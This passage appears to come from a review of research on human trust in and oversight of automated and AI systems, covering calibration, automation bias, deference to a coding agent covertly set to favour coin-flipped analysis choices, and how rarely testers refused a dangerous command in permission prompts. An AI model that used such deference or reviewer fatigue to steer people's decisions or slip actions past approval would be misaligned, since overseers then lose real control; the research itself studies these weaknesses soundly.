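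*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) covered 30 studies and found that the factors had an average effect on trust of 0.48 standard deviations. In the 16 studies that reported correlations, trust correlated more strongly with features of the system (0.41) than with features of the person (0.16). Squaring these correlations shows that system features account for about 17% of the variation in trust and personal features for under 3%. There were too few studies to estimate the effect of the environment.

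Lee and See sort what people learn about a system into its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They argue that trust is more stable when it rests on more than one of these. Someone who trusts a system only because it has worked so far may lose that trust after a single failure.

A factor that increases trust does not necessarily improve reliance. In the first RoboLeader experiment, the group that caught the most errors also trusted the agent least. But in another experiment, described by Lee and See, people with a stronger general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with a weaker tendency. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

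### Why average reliability is not enough

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. A person who knows only that an AI is right 90% of the time can't tell which of its answers to override. If they accepted a random 90% of its answers, they would override 10% of the correct ones and only 10% of the errors. On a yes-or-no task, that gives 82% accuracy, compared with 90% for accepting everything. To do better than 90%, the person has to know something about individual answers.

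Lee and See therefore add two properties of well-matched trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. Specificity is whether trust differs between the system's functions, or between situations where it works well and those where it works badly.

Suppose an AI is right on 95% of clear scans and 70% of blurred ones, and 20% of scans are blurred. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A physician who is right on 85% of the blurred scans might still rely on the AI for every scan because its overall accuracy is high. If she read only the blurred scans herself, overall accuracy would rise to 93%.

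The trivia players studied by Gor and colleagues had this kind of specific trust. On questions where the fastest player answers, a team could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own, but would still see its suggestions later on questions that allowed discussion. Teams muted AIs up to 30% more on topics that were difficult for the AIs, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams earned more points than they would have without muting, and these eight achieved 79% of the largest possible gain.

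### Overriding as a detection task

A person with specific trust must still find the AI's errors among the blurred scans. Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study how people detect faint signals, and it also describes this task. Each answer from the AI arouses some degree of suspicion, and the person overrides the answer when that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Errors arouse more suspicion on average than correct answers, but the two ranges overlap.

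The threshold reflects the person's willingness to override. Their ability to tell errors from correct answers is called *d′* ("d-prime"), the gap between the average suspicion for errors and for correct answers, in standard deviations. If suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, then

*c* = Φ(*d′* + Φ⁻¹(*f*))

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation.

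Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a person overrides 5% of its correct answers. Since Φ⁻¹(0.05) is −1.645, a person with a *d′* of 1 catches Φ(−1.645 + 1), or about 26%, of the errors. Team accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.26, or 88.1%, which is worse than the AI alone. With a *d′* of 2, the person catches about 64% of the errors and the team reaches 91.9%.

| Correct answers overridden (*f*) | *d′* = 0 | *d′* = 1 | *d′* = 2 | *d′* = 3 |
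|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 86.0% | 88.1% | 91.9% | 94.6% |
| 20% | 74.0% | 77.6% | 80.8% | 81.8% |

With the best possible threshold, someone with a *d′* of 1 would override almost nothing, and the team's accuracy would be 90.1%, a tenth of a percentage point higher than the AI's alone. Adjusting how much this person trusts the AI can stop them from making the team less accurate than the AI, but it can't make the team much more accurate.

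Using the formula in reverse gives a rough *d′* for some of the experiments in earlier sections. These estimates treat each group as one person, which can understate how well individuals tell errors from correct outputs.

| Experiment | Correct answers overridden (*f*) | Errors overridden (*c*) | Approximate *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam problems, answer only | 39% | 47% | 0.2 |
| Used-car prices | 28% | 39% | 0.3 |
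| Exam problems, full reasoning trace | 24% | 45% | 0.6 |
| RoboLeader, recommendation only | 7% | 46% | 1.4 |
| RoboLeader, with the reason | 9% | 81% | 2.2 |

RoboLeader's operators had the information they needed to spot a bad detour, while the people judging exam problems could not solve most of them. The difference in *d′* is probably due more to what people knew than to how much they trusted the system.

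### Willingness and ability in practice

Berger and colleagues compared giving people AI advice with having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If the two disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. Separate judgment was more accurate than AI advice in all ten data sets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

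The second person had this advantage mainly because people who received advice had already chosen an answer and were reluctant to give it up, not because the second person judged the AI better. In cases of disagreement, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a *d′* of about 0.5. People who received advice sided with it 34% and 20% of the time, a *d′* of about 0.4.

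The averages give an estimate of how many correct answers people lose through that reluctance. In 1,000 cases, the AI would disagree with the person about 340 times, and it would be right in about 210 of those cases and wrong in about 130. People who received advice would end up right in about 175 of the 340 cases, and the second person in about 210. Accepting the AI's answer every time would also give 210, so greater willingness to follow the AI accounts for the whole gain. To get the other 130 cases right as well, people would have to be better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

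A display can change both people's willingness to follow an aid's advice and their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by *d′*. In the experiment with 131 students, the richer display raised *d′* but also made people more inclined to agree with the aid. These changes cancelled out when the advice was wrong, so people rejected no more wrong advice than before. The labels showing the aid's confidence changed people's willingness to override it but not *d′*.

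Confidence information can still help if it separates right answers from wrong ones well enough. In that experiment, advice with the lower confidence label was right about 60% of the time. The same article describes McGuirl and Sarter's study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. Many pilots rejected all the low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy at that rate, and pilots who saw the system's confidence were less likely to follow bad advice.

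*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses detection theory to show that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its confidence is more informative. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time and equally confident in every answer. Another is right 85% of the time overall. It is confident in 80% of cases and gets 97.5% of those right, but it is unsure in the rest and gets only 35% of those right. If a person handles the unsure cases and gets 80% of them right, the second AI and the person together are right 94% of the time.

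Accuracy and agreement rates can hide changes in how people decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that a recommendation can alter how much evidence a person requires to reach a conclusion, even if their accuracy stays the same. Two radiologists with equal scores may therefore make different mistakes, one missing tumours and the other ordering unnecessary tests.

### When an AI gets worse during use

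Schlicker and colleagues designed the heart-sound experiment to test whether physicians would notice an AI failing. Of their 48 participants, 38% were final-year medical students, 40% were resident physicians and 23% were more experienced. All learned at the start that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation. They then classified 40 heart sounds in four blocks of ten, and the AI became less reliable with each block.

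| Average | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI reliability | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 81.5% | 58.3% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |

Trust fell by only 0.37 points while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong, which is very poor resolution in Lee and See's terms. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and even when asked directly, only 37.5% said they had noticed it.

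Participants could see evidence that something had changed in how often they disagreed with the AI. Someone who classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly without help, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would disagree with it on about a quarter of cases in the first block and on 80% in the last. But the trials included no feedback on the correct answers, so a participant who kept disagreeing with the AI had to work out which of them was wrong.

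Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer. Their accuracy at that stage did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but their confidence did, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy may have led people to question their own judgment instead of the AI's.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, people who answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. The researchers expected the opposite, and the result needs replication because each group had 24 people.

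The experiment has other limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results. In the last block, the effects of the mismatched sound and picture cannot be separated from those of the AI's total failure. Physicians normally know more about a patient than one heart sound, and real malfunctions may develop more slowly or come and go. But clinics have distractions and time pressure, which could make a failing AI even harder to notice.

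### Confidence in oneself

The heart-sound results show why measuring trust in the AI is not enough to predict reliance. A person who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time will tend to accept its answer if they put their own chance of being right at 60%, and override it if they put that chance at 90%. Lee and See list self-confidence among the influences on reliance that are separate from trust.

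Too much self-confidence can harm a team's performance as much as too little. Gor and colleagues' trivia teams sometimes started with a wrong answer that one of their AIs agreed with, while the other AI had the right answer. In these cases, the teams failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time, and strong teams were especially prone to this. The players treated the agreement as confirmation, but an AI can agree with a person because both have made the same mistake.

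Both problems come from misjudging one's own accuracy, but the physicians needed more confidence in what they heard, while the trivia teams needed less in their first guess. A general warning not to trust the AI too much might have helped the physicians, but it would have made the trivia players even less willing to change a wrong answer.

### Telling people to adjust their trust

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), an experiment from the University of Western Australia, tested a more targeted warning. Participants managed uncrewed vehicles and agreed or disagreed with automated advice on each mission. Everyone used both a more transparent and a less transparent display. Some participants also received trust calibration feedback, a warning to take their time and check the display carefully if their trust was inappropriate.

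The more transparent display led to more accurate use of the advice, faster decisions and a lower perceived workload. The feedback did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of transparency.

Detection theory may explain this result. A transparent display can show where the system went wrong, which raises *d′*. A reminder to be careful contains no information about the advice, so it helps only if people could have found the error by looking harder. Another kind of feedback on trust might work better, such as a message naming the type of case in which the system tends to fail, because it would tell people what to look for.

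### Trust after an error

Trust often recovers if a system starts working well again. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, studied people's first drive with an automated vehicle. Their trust fell after the car malfunctioned or asked them to take over, then returned as the drive continued without errors. People who had received clear information about the system beforehand did not show this drop.

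Whether it is good to prevent the drop in trust depends on what drivers learn from the failure. If they already know that the car cannot handle roadworks, they learn nothing new when it hands over control there, so their trust should stay the same. If the car brakes for no apparent reason on an empty road, they have learned about an unexpected fault and should trust it less, at least until they know the cause.

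People may also react to errors at the wrong time. In the trivia tournament, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its teammates immediately asked to mute it. But Gor and colleagues estimate that 73% of muting decisions came too late, after the AI may already have lost the team points. Another 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a 20-question game.

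Muting an AI too early can be hard to correct, because people who stop using a system no longer see when it is right and may keep distrusting it after the problem is gone. The trivia teams were partly protected from this because a muted AI's suggestions still appeared on the discussion questions, so players could see whether it had improved.

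## Automation bias, complacency and deference

Suppose a hospital pharmacist uses software that recommends drugs and doses. She is complacent if she approves its recommendations without opening the patients' records, even though the software fails often enough to warrant a look. She will then miss its errors. She shows automation bias if she opens a record, sees a kidney test that makes the dose unsafe, and approves the dose anyway because the software recommended it. If two drugs suit the patient equally well and she picks the one the software recommends, she is deferring to it, which is not a mistake here but means she did not really make the choice herself.

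| | What the person does | How researchers can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Looks too seldom | Record how often people check, and compare that with how often the system fails |
| Automation bias | Looks, but lets the output stand in for their own judgement | Supply evidence that contradicts the output, and see whether people use it |
| Deference | Takes the system's side on a question with no single right answer | Pick the system's side at random, and see whether people's answers follow it |

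Error counts alone cannot tell complacency from automation bias, because an unsafe dose gets through whether a pharmacist never opened the patient's record or opened it and ignored the test result in it. Automation bias can produce both kinds of error that aviation researchers distinguish: omissions, where people miss a problem that the system did not report, and commissions, where they act on a wrong recommendation.

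### Why checking lapses

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), explain complacency by how operators divide their attention. An operator with several tasks cannot watch all of them, so it makes sense to give less attention to an automated task that rarely goes wrong. In the experiments they review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They see automation bias as partly an attention problem too, since a person can have evidence on the screen that contradicts the automation and give it too little thought.

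In the classic demonstration, an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people without pilot training were responsible for three jobs in a simulated cockpit. They kept a moving marker on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. When the system missed a fault, the participant had to notice and fix it. The system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56% for some participants, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others.

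People using the systems with constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults that the automation missed, compared with about 82% for people using the system with changing reliability. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the engine, and they caught nearly all the missed faults, whether or not the reliability changed. So people could see the faults, but in the first experiment they didn't have enough attention to spare. Rare failures can't fully explain the result either, since one of the constant systems missed almost half of the faults. People seem to have little reason to keep checking a system that behaves the same way for an hour.

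Experienced operators have this problem too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air-traffic controllers a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict, fewer controllers noticed it than when they worked without the device.

Some reduction in checking is reasonable, though, and one can calculate roughly how much. Suppose each look costs *v*, a failure happens every *m* minutes on average, and each minute that it goes unnoticed costs *u*. Someone who looks every *T* minutes pays *v*/*T* per minute for looking. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, which adds *uT*/(2*m*). The total is lowest when

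*T* = √(2*vm*/*u*)

Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each check of an automated system and 12 points for each minute a failure goes unnoticed. If the system fails every 10 hours on average, checking every 10 minutes minimizes the average loss. If it fails only every 1,000 hours, the best interval is 100 minutes. The operator of the more reliable system then takes 50 minutes on average to notice a failure instead of 5, even though both operators check as often as they should. Slow detection alone therefore doesn't prove complacency. Researchers also have to show that the operator checked less often than the failures warranted, which few studies of complacency attempt.

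By the same formula, the best checking rate is proportional to the square root of the failure rate, so a system that fails a hundredth as often still needs a tenth as many checks. An operator who cut checks in proportion to failures would make only a hundredth as many, which is too few.

Operators also have to estimate the failure rate, and a long period without errors is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. A system that errs in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. Checking less distorts the estimate further. If the pharmacist checks one recommendation in ten, she will find about one of the ten errors the software makes in 1,000 cases. Unless she remembers how few she checked, she will think its error rate is a tenth of what it is, and she may then check even less.

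### When people look and still agree

Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator where an automated alert falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine indicators were normal. Every pilot who received the alert shut down the engine, though the same pilots said in interviews that they would not do so on such an alert alone. Checking more often would not have helped them.

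Skill does not reliably protect people from automation bias. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool.

Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version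 in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and in 76.1% with flawed advice.

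These averages understate the damage, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three cases with sound advice, its first choice was right only about 62% of the time on the three with flawed advice. At that rate, the physicians still usually reached the right diagnosis despite the wrong advice, and did much better than those in the simulated consultations described earlier, who repeated more than half of the AI's errors.

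### Whether automation is to blame

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors lowered performance by inducing automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A physician will also make worse diagnoses after receiving a mislabelled blood test or a mistaken opinion from a colleague, which nobody would call automation bias.

The objection is right about what the trial can show. Both groups had access to AI advice, so the comparison isolates the effect of errors in the advice, not the effect of the advice coming from a machine. A lower score also doesn't show whether physicians stopped weighing the evidence themselves, since the faulty advice could have led them to the wrong diagnosis even if they weighed it carefully with everything else.

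To settle the matter, researchers could give physicians identically worded recommendations, some right and some wrong, and tell one group that the source is an AI and another that it is a colleague with the same record of accuracy. A third group should get no recommendations. The researchers would also need to record what else each physician looked up.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice does equal harm under both labels, and physicians look up equally much | The ordinary effect of wrong information |
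| Under the AI label, wrong advice does more harm and right advice more good | People are more willing to follow an AI, but no worse at judging its advice |
| Under the AI label, wrong advice does more harm, right advice does no more good, and physicians look up less | The AI's output replaces their own search for evidence |

Wrong advice from such a tool harms a hospital's patients under either explanation, but the remedies differ. If wrong information is the whole problem, the hospital needs a more accurate AI, but if the AI label makes physicians stop looking, greater accuracy could make them look even less. Qazi's group has since tested whether nudges reduce the effect, which is useful to know under either explanation.

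### Learning from patients who contradict the AI

Physicians in Qazi's trial did not find out whether their diagnoses were right. In the two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 223 physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. An AI had classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered, but most still did not discover that the AI was wrong.

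The classification was irrelevant because both kinds of patient recovered at the same rates. The drug worked in the first experiment but had no effect in the second. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the percentage of patients who recovered with the drug minus the percentage who recovered without it.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
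|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

It was not absurd for the physicians to believe the AI a little longer, because their own decisions hid much of the evidence from them. Finding out whether a drug works requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones, but in the first experiment the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left three for comparison. A modest difference between the two kinds of patient would also have been hard to rule out. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could easily make recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points.

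The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and 70% recovered either way. If the physicians used the scale as intended, they believed the drug raised the recovery rate by between 47 and 68 points, far more than chance would usually produce in a session of that size. People also make this mistake without AI. Vinas and colleagues point out that people often credit a useless treatment when they use it a lot and many patients recover anyway. The AI contributed the gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of patient.

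Even that gap may not depend on the AI. In an earlier version of the study, the same research group found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, without describing the classification as AI-based. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu only indirectly, because both the participants and the label changed. Also, physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability and their general attitudes to AI had no significant effect on how often they followed its classification.

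Real physicians would know more about each patient and could ask whether anyone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues gave participants no information about validation, so many probably assumed that someone had done it. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, which is good advice for most classifications.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

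A physician who cannot tell whether a patient needs a drug can order another test or ask a specialist. Most experiments on AI advice leave out this option and make people choose an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that include it.

All participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of an animated turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also ask an AI. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI was nearly always wrong.

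In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. A replication found 44% and 3%. Across the experiments with no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for people with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. The AI replaced right answers that people would have given on their own, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

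Three of the experiments also tested whether money made people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. In the third experiment, where they got a reminder of this before every question, the incentive raised the share of declined questions from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. The incentive also led people with AI to consult it less, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and to get more answers right.

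With money at stake, people who had AI still answered only 16% of questions correctly. They declined 8% and got about 76% wrong, losing about 36 cents on average, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. Results were much the same in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

Whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what a person knows at the time, so Marcoccia and colleagues are too quick to argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the results because the advice was usually wrong. The participants had no feedback and no particular reason to suspect that the AI was bad at film details. Someone who had found AI helpful with other questions could reasonably have expected it to help with these. The experiments do show that people almost stop saying "I don't know" when an answer is available, even where that would have been the better response. Nobody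 has yet tested whether this happens to the same degree when the AI is usually right, in which case it might do little harm.

The results also bear on whether people treat AI advice differently from human advice. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research showing that people usually move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice, and the participants in their own study seem to have moved much further. But people also take more advice on subjects they know little about, which may explain the difference, since few people remember details like the colour of a turtle. A fair comparison would have needed a group that received the same wrong answers from a human adviser.

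### Following an agent when both options are defensible

The tasks in all of these experiments had right answers, but much expert work doesn't. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its own product. The full paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment.

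Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized a voluntary advisory service for its farms and wanted to know whether to extend the service to all of them or end it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before it would extend the service.

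Five decisions had two reasonable options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

- measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- adjust for differences between farms, or compare how farms changed over time
- estimate the effect for all member farms or only for those enrolled
- count every farm equally or weight farms by production
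- recommend extending the service or ending it

For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The participants did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to switch its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That rate would result if the agent determined 72% of the decisions and participants made the other 28% without regard to it, agreeing with it half the time (0.72 + 0.28/2 = 0.86). The 72% matches the 72-point change the researchers report in how often participants chose an option depending on whether the agent favoured it.

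None of this counts as automation bias in the sense used for the pilots or physicians. The formula for team accuracy requires knowing which of the system's answers are right, and here both options were defensible. As Herdagdelen and colleagues point out, research on overreliance usually assumes a right answer, so it cannot classify an analyst who follows the agent to a reasonable choice. A reviewer looking for mistakes would find none in that choice. The agent also seems to have prevented many mistakes. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without it and 6% of those done with it, and says the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent.

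Deference makes people's judgments less independent. Suppose 100 analysts would split evenly between two methods if left alone, but all work with agents that favour the same one. If they follow the agents as often as Anthropic's participants did, 86 will choose that method. A reader would see broad agreement among experts, but much of it would have come from one source. Agents do favour particular options without being told to. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that an agent with no assigned preference chose the same five options in 91% of runs. However, an agent not instructed to argue for its choice may persuade fewer people.

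Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. They knew the methods but not farming, and the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Accepting a reasonable default when one has no opinion involves little deference. But participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 points more often than when it agreed. This is better evidence of the agent's influence than the 86% figure, although it comes from a minority of the decisions.

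In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) notes that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. The film experiments fit this, since people consulted the AI less when money was at stake. Researchers could test it directly by repeating the trial with analysts working on a policy they care about.

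### Whether the analysts knew

When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Participants may have known how much the agent influenced them even though their justifications left it out, because people asked to justify a method normally give reasons for it rather than name whoever suggested it. An analyst convinced by a good argument can repeat it in good faith, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. The omission is a problem mainly for readers of the justification, who can't tell from it where the reasoning came from.

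People also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers asked estate agents and students to value houses with manipulated listing prices. The agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the house, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Anthropic's trial is therefore open to the same objection as Qazi's, that a persuasive human colleague with randomly assigned preferences might have done as well as Claude. Testing this would require a trial that includes such a colleague.

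### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent's preference had a smaller and less certain effect on the recommendation to extend or end the service. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.069). It is also unclear whether the agent led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate (a 23-point difference, *p* = 0.110).

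One reason is the small sample. Each participant made four decisions about methods but only one recommendation. A simple comparison of two groups of about 25 people has a margin of error of roughly 27 points either way, so a real 17-point effect could easily fail to show up clearly.

Another possibility is that the agent had most of its influence earlier, when analysts chose a measure, a method, a set of farms and a weighting. After those choices, the data produce an estimate, and the board's threshold of 3% to 4% largely determines the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four randomly assigned preferences about methods correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis needs repeating on a new sample, because it had only 50 people spread over 16 possible combinations of preferences. If the result holds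 up, asking an organization's experts to think independently only about the final recommendation will be too late, because the agent's preferences will already have shaped the estimate.

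## Workload and the number of systems one person can supervise

Questioning every choice an agent makes takes time and attention, and an analyst who directs four agents has to divide both among them. Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up. Difficulty is a property of the task itself. A crosswind landing is equally difficult whoever flies it, but it takes up far more of a student pilot's capacity than a captain's. Effort is how hard the person tries, which is partly a choice. A student who stops answering the radio during the landing reduces their effort but not the difficulty of the landing.

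### Measuring workload

Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate a task on six scales (mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration), and researchers combine the ratings into one score. Because the score includes effort and frustration, it can rise even when people have less to do.

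This seems to happen with some kinds of adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and system as conditions change. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies and found that adaptive automation lowered workload ratings by about 0.50 standard deviations, compared with fixed automation or none. But when the system took over because the operator's performance had slipped, operators sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than under other arrangements, possibly because they worried about losing control of the task.

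Researchers can also give people an extra task and see how much of it they complete. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine someone who steers a robot past trees while counting the birds nesting in them. If a new interface lets this person count more birds without slowing the robot, steering must take less attention. In an experiment they cite, people did more mental arithmetic while driving a more autonomous robot. But the extra task adds to the workload, and a person who neglects the robot to count birds will seem to have spare capacity.

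Physiological signals such as heart rate and gaze can indicate workload without asking the operator questions or adding a task. They are harder to interpret, because fear or climbing stairs can also raise heart rate. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that eye trackers are impractical in many places where robots are useful.

A cruder measure is busy time, the share of a shift that an operator spends actively working. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Their own experiment shows that this measure can mislead.

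### Too much work and too little

Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operator changed their plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven such events and one with 13.

In the busier session, drones waited significantly longer for help. Some waited because the operator was dealing with another drone, and people can solve only one complex problem at a time. More often, the operator had not noticed that the drone needed help, which accounted for 72% of all waiting time in the busy session and 63% in the quiet one.

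Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed if a drone needed help while the operator was doing nothing else. A measure of busy time would have counted those minutes as rest, even though the operator had lost track of the mission. But the researchers inferred inactivity from mouse clicks and screen records, so some of these operators may have been thinking.

Underload can have a similar effect, as with the fleet overseer whose mind wanders, but the experimental evidence is thinner. In a few of the studies Johnson pooled, participants complained of boredom when the automation left them little to do. In the quiet drone session, people overlooked problems even though they had few to solve, but they overlooked more in the busy session, so the quiet was not necessarily the cause.

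Claude Code, a coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Approving a command takes almost no thought, and nearly all commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked through such prompts without knowing what the study was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

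Monotony is a plausible reason for the decline, but Anthropic did not measure workload, and the testers may have been tired instead. They also had little to lose because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own code. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check.

### From doing to checking

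Automation often changes the kind of work people do without reducing the amount. A programmer who hands a task to an agent no longer writes the code but still has to specify the task, answer the agent's questions and check the result.

Checking an AI agent's work can take longer than the agent took to produce it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that coding agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At those rates, ten minutes of an agent's output takes between 35 minutes and an hour and 40 minutes to read, so a person who reads everything will not keep up with even one agent that writes continuously.

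Advice meant to help people manage their workload can add to it. In the drone experiment, the researchers compared four versions of a planning display, with three people using each. One version highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended schedule changes. Its users became so absorbed in adjusting the future schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing. In the busy session, their drones waited in the queue for as long as those of people who had only a table of times.

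### The fan-out estimate

Engineers estimate how many systems one person can supervise with a quantity called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed for robots. Suppose a system can be left alone for *N* minutes and then needs a check that takes *I* minutes. One full cycle lasts *N* + *I* minutes, and in that time the person can check (*N* + *I*)/*I* systems. So

Fan-out = *N*/*I* + 1

If each system can run alone for ten minutes (*N* = 10) and each check takes two minutes (*I* = 2), one person can supervise six systems. While the first system runs alone, the person checks the other five and returns just in time. If the person also reads each system's reasons, and this doubles the length of a check, the number of systems falls to 3.5.

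Transparency therefore reduces the number of systems one person can supervise. That number can recover if reading the reasons lets the person catch problems early and leave each system alone for longer. With four-minute checks, *N* would have to rise from 10 minutes to 20 for the person to supervise six systems again.

A higher fan-out also does not always mean that more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich note that making a robot drive more slowly can increase *N*, because the robot then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The person could supervise more robots, but each would achieve less.

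### Relaxing the assumptions

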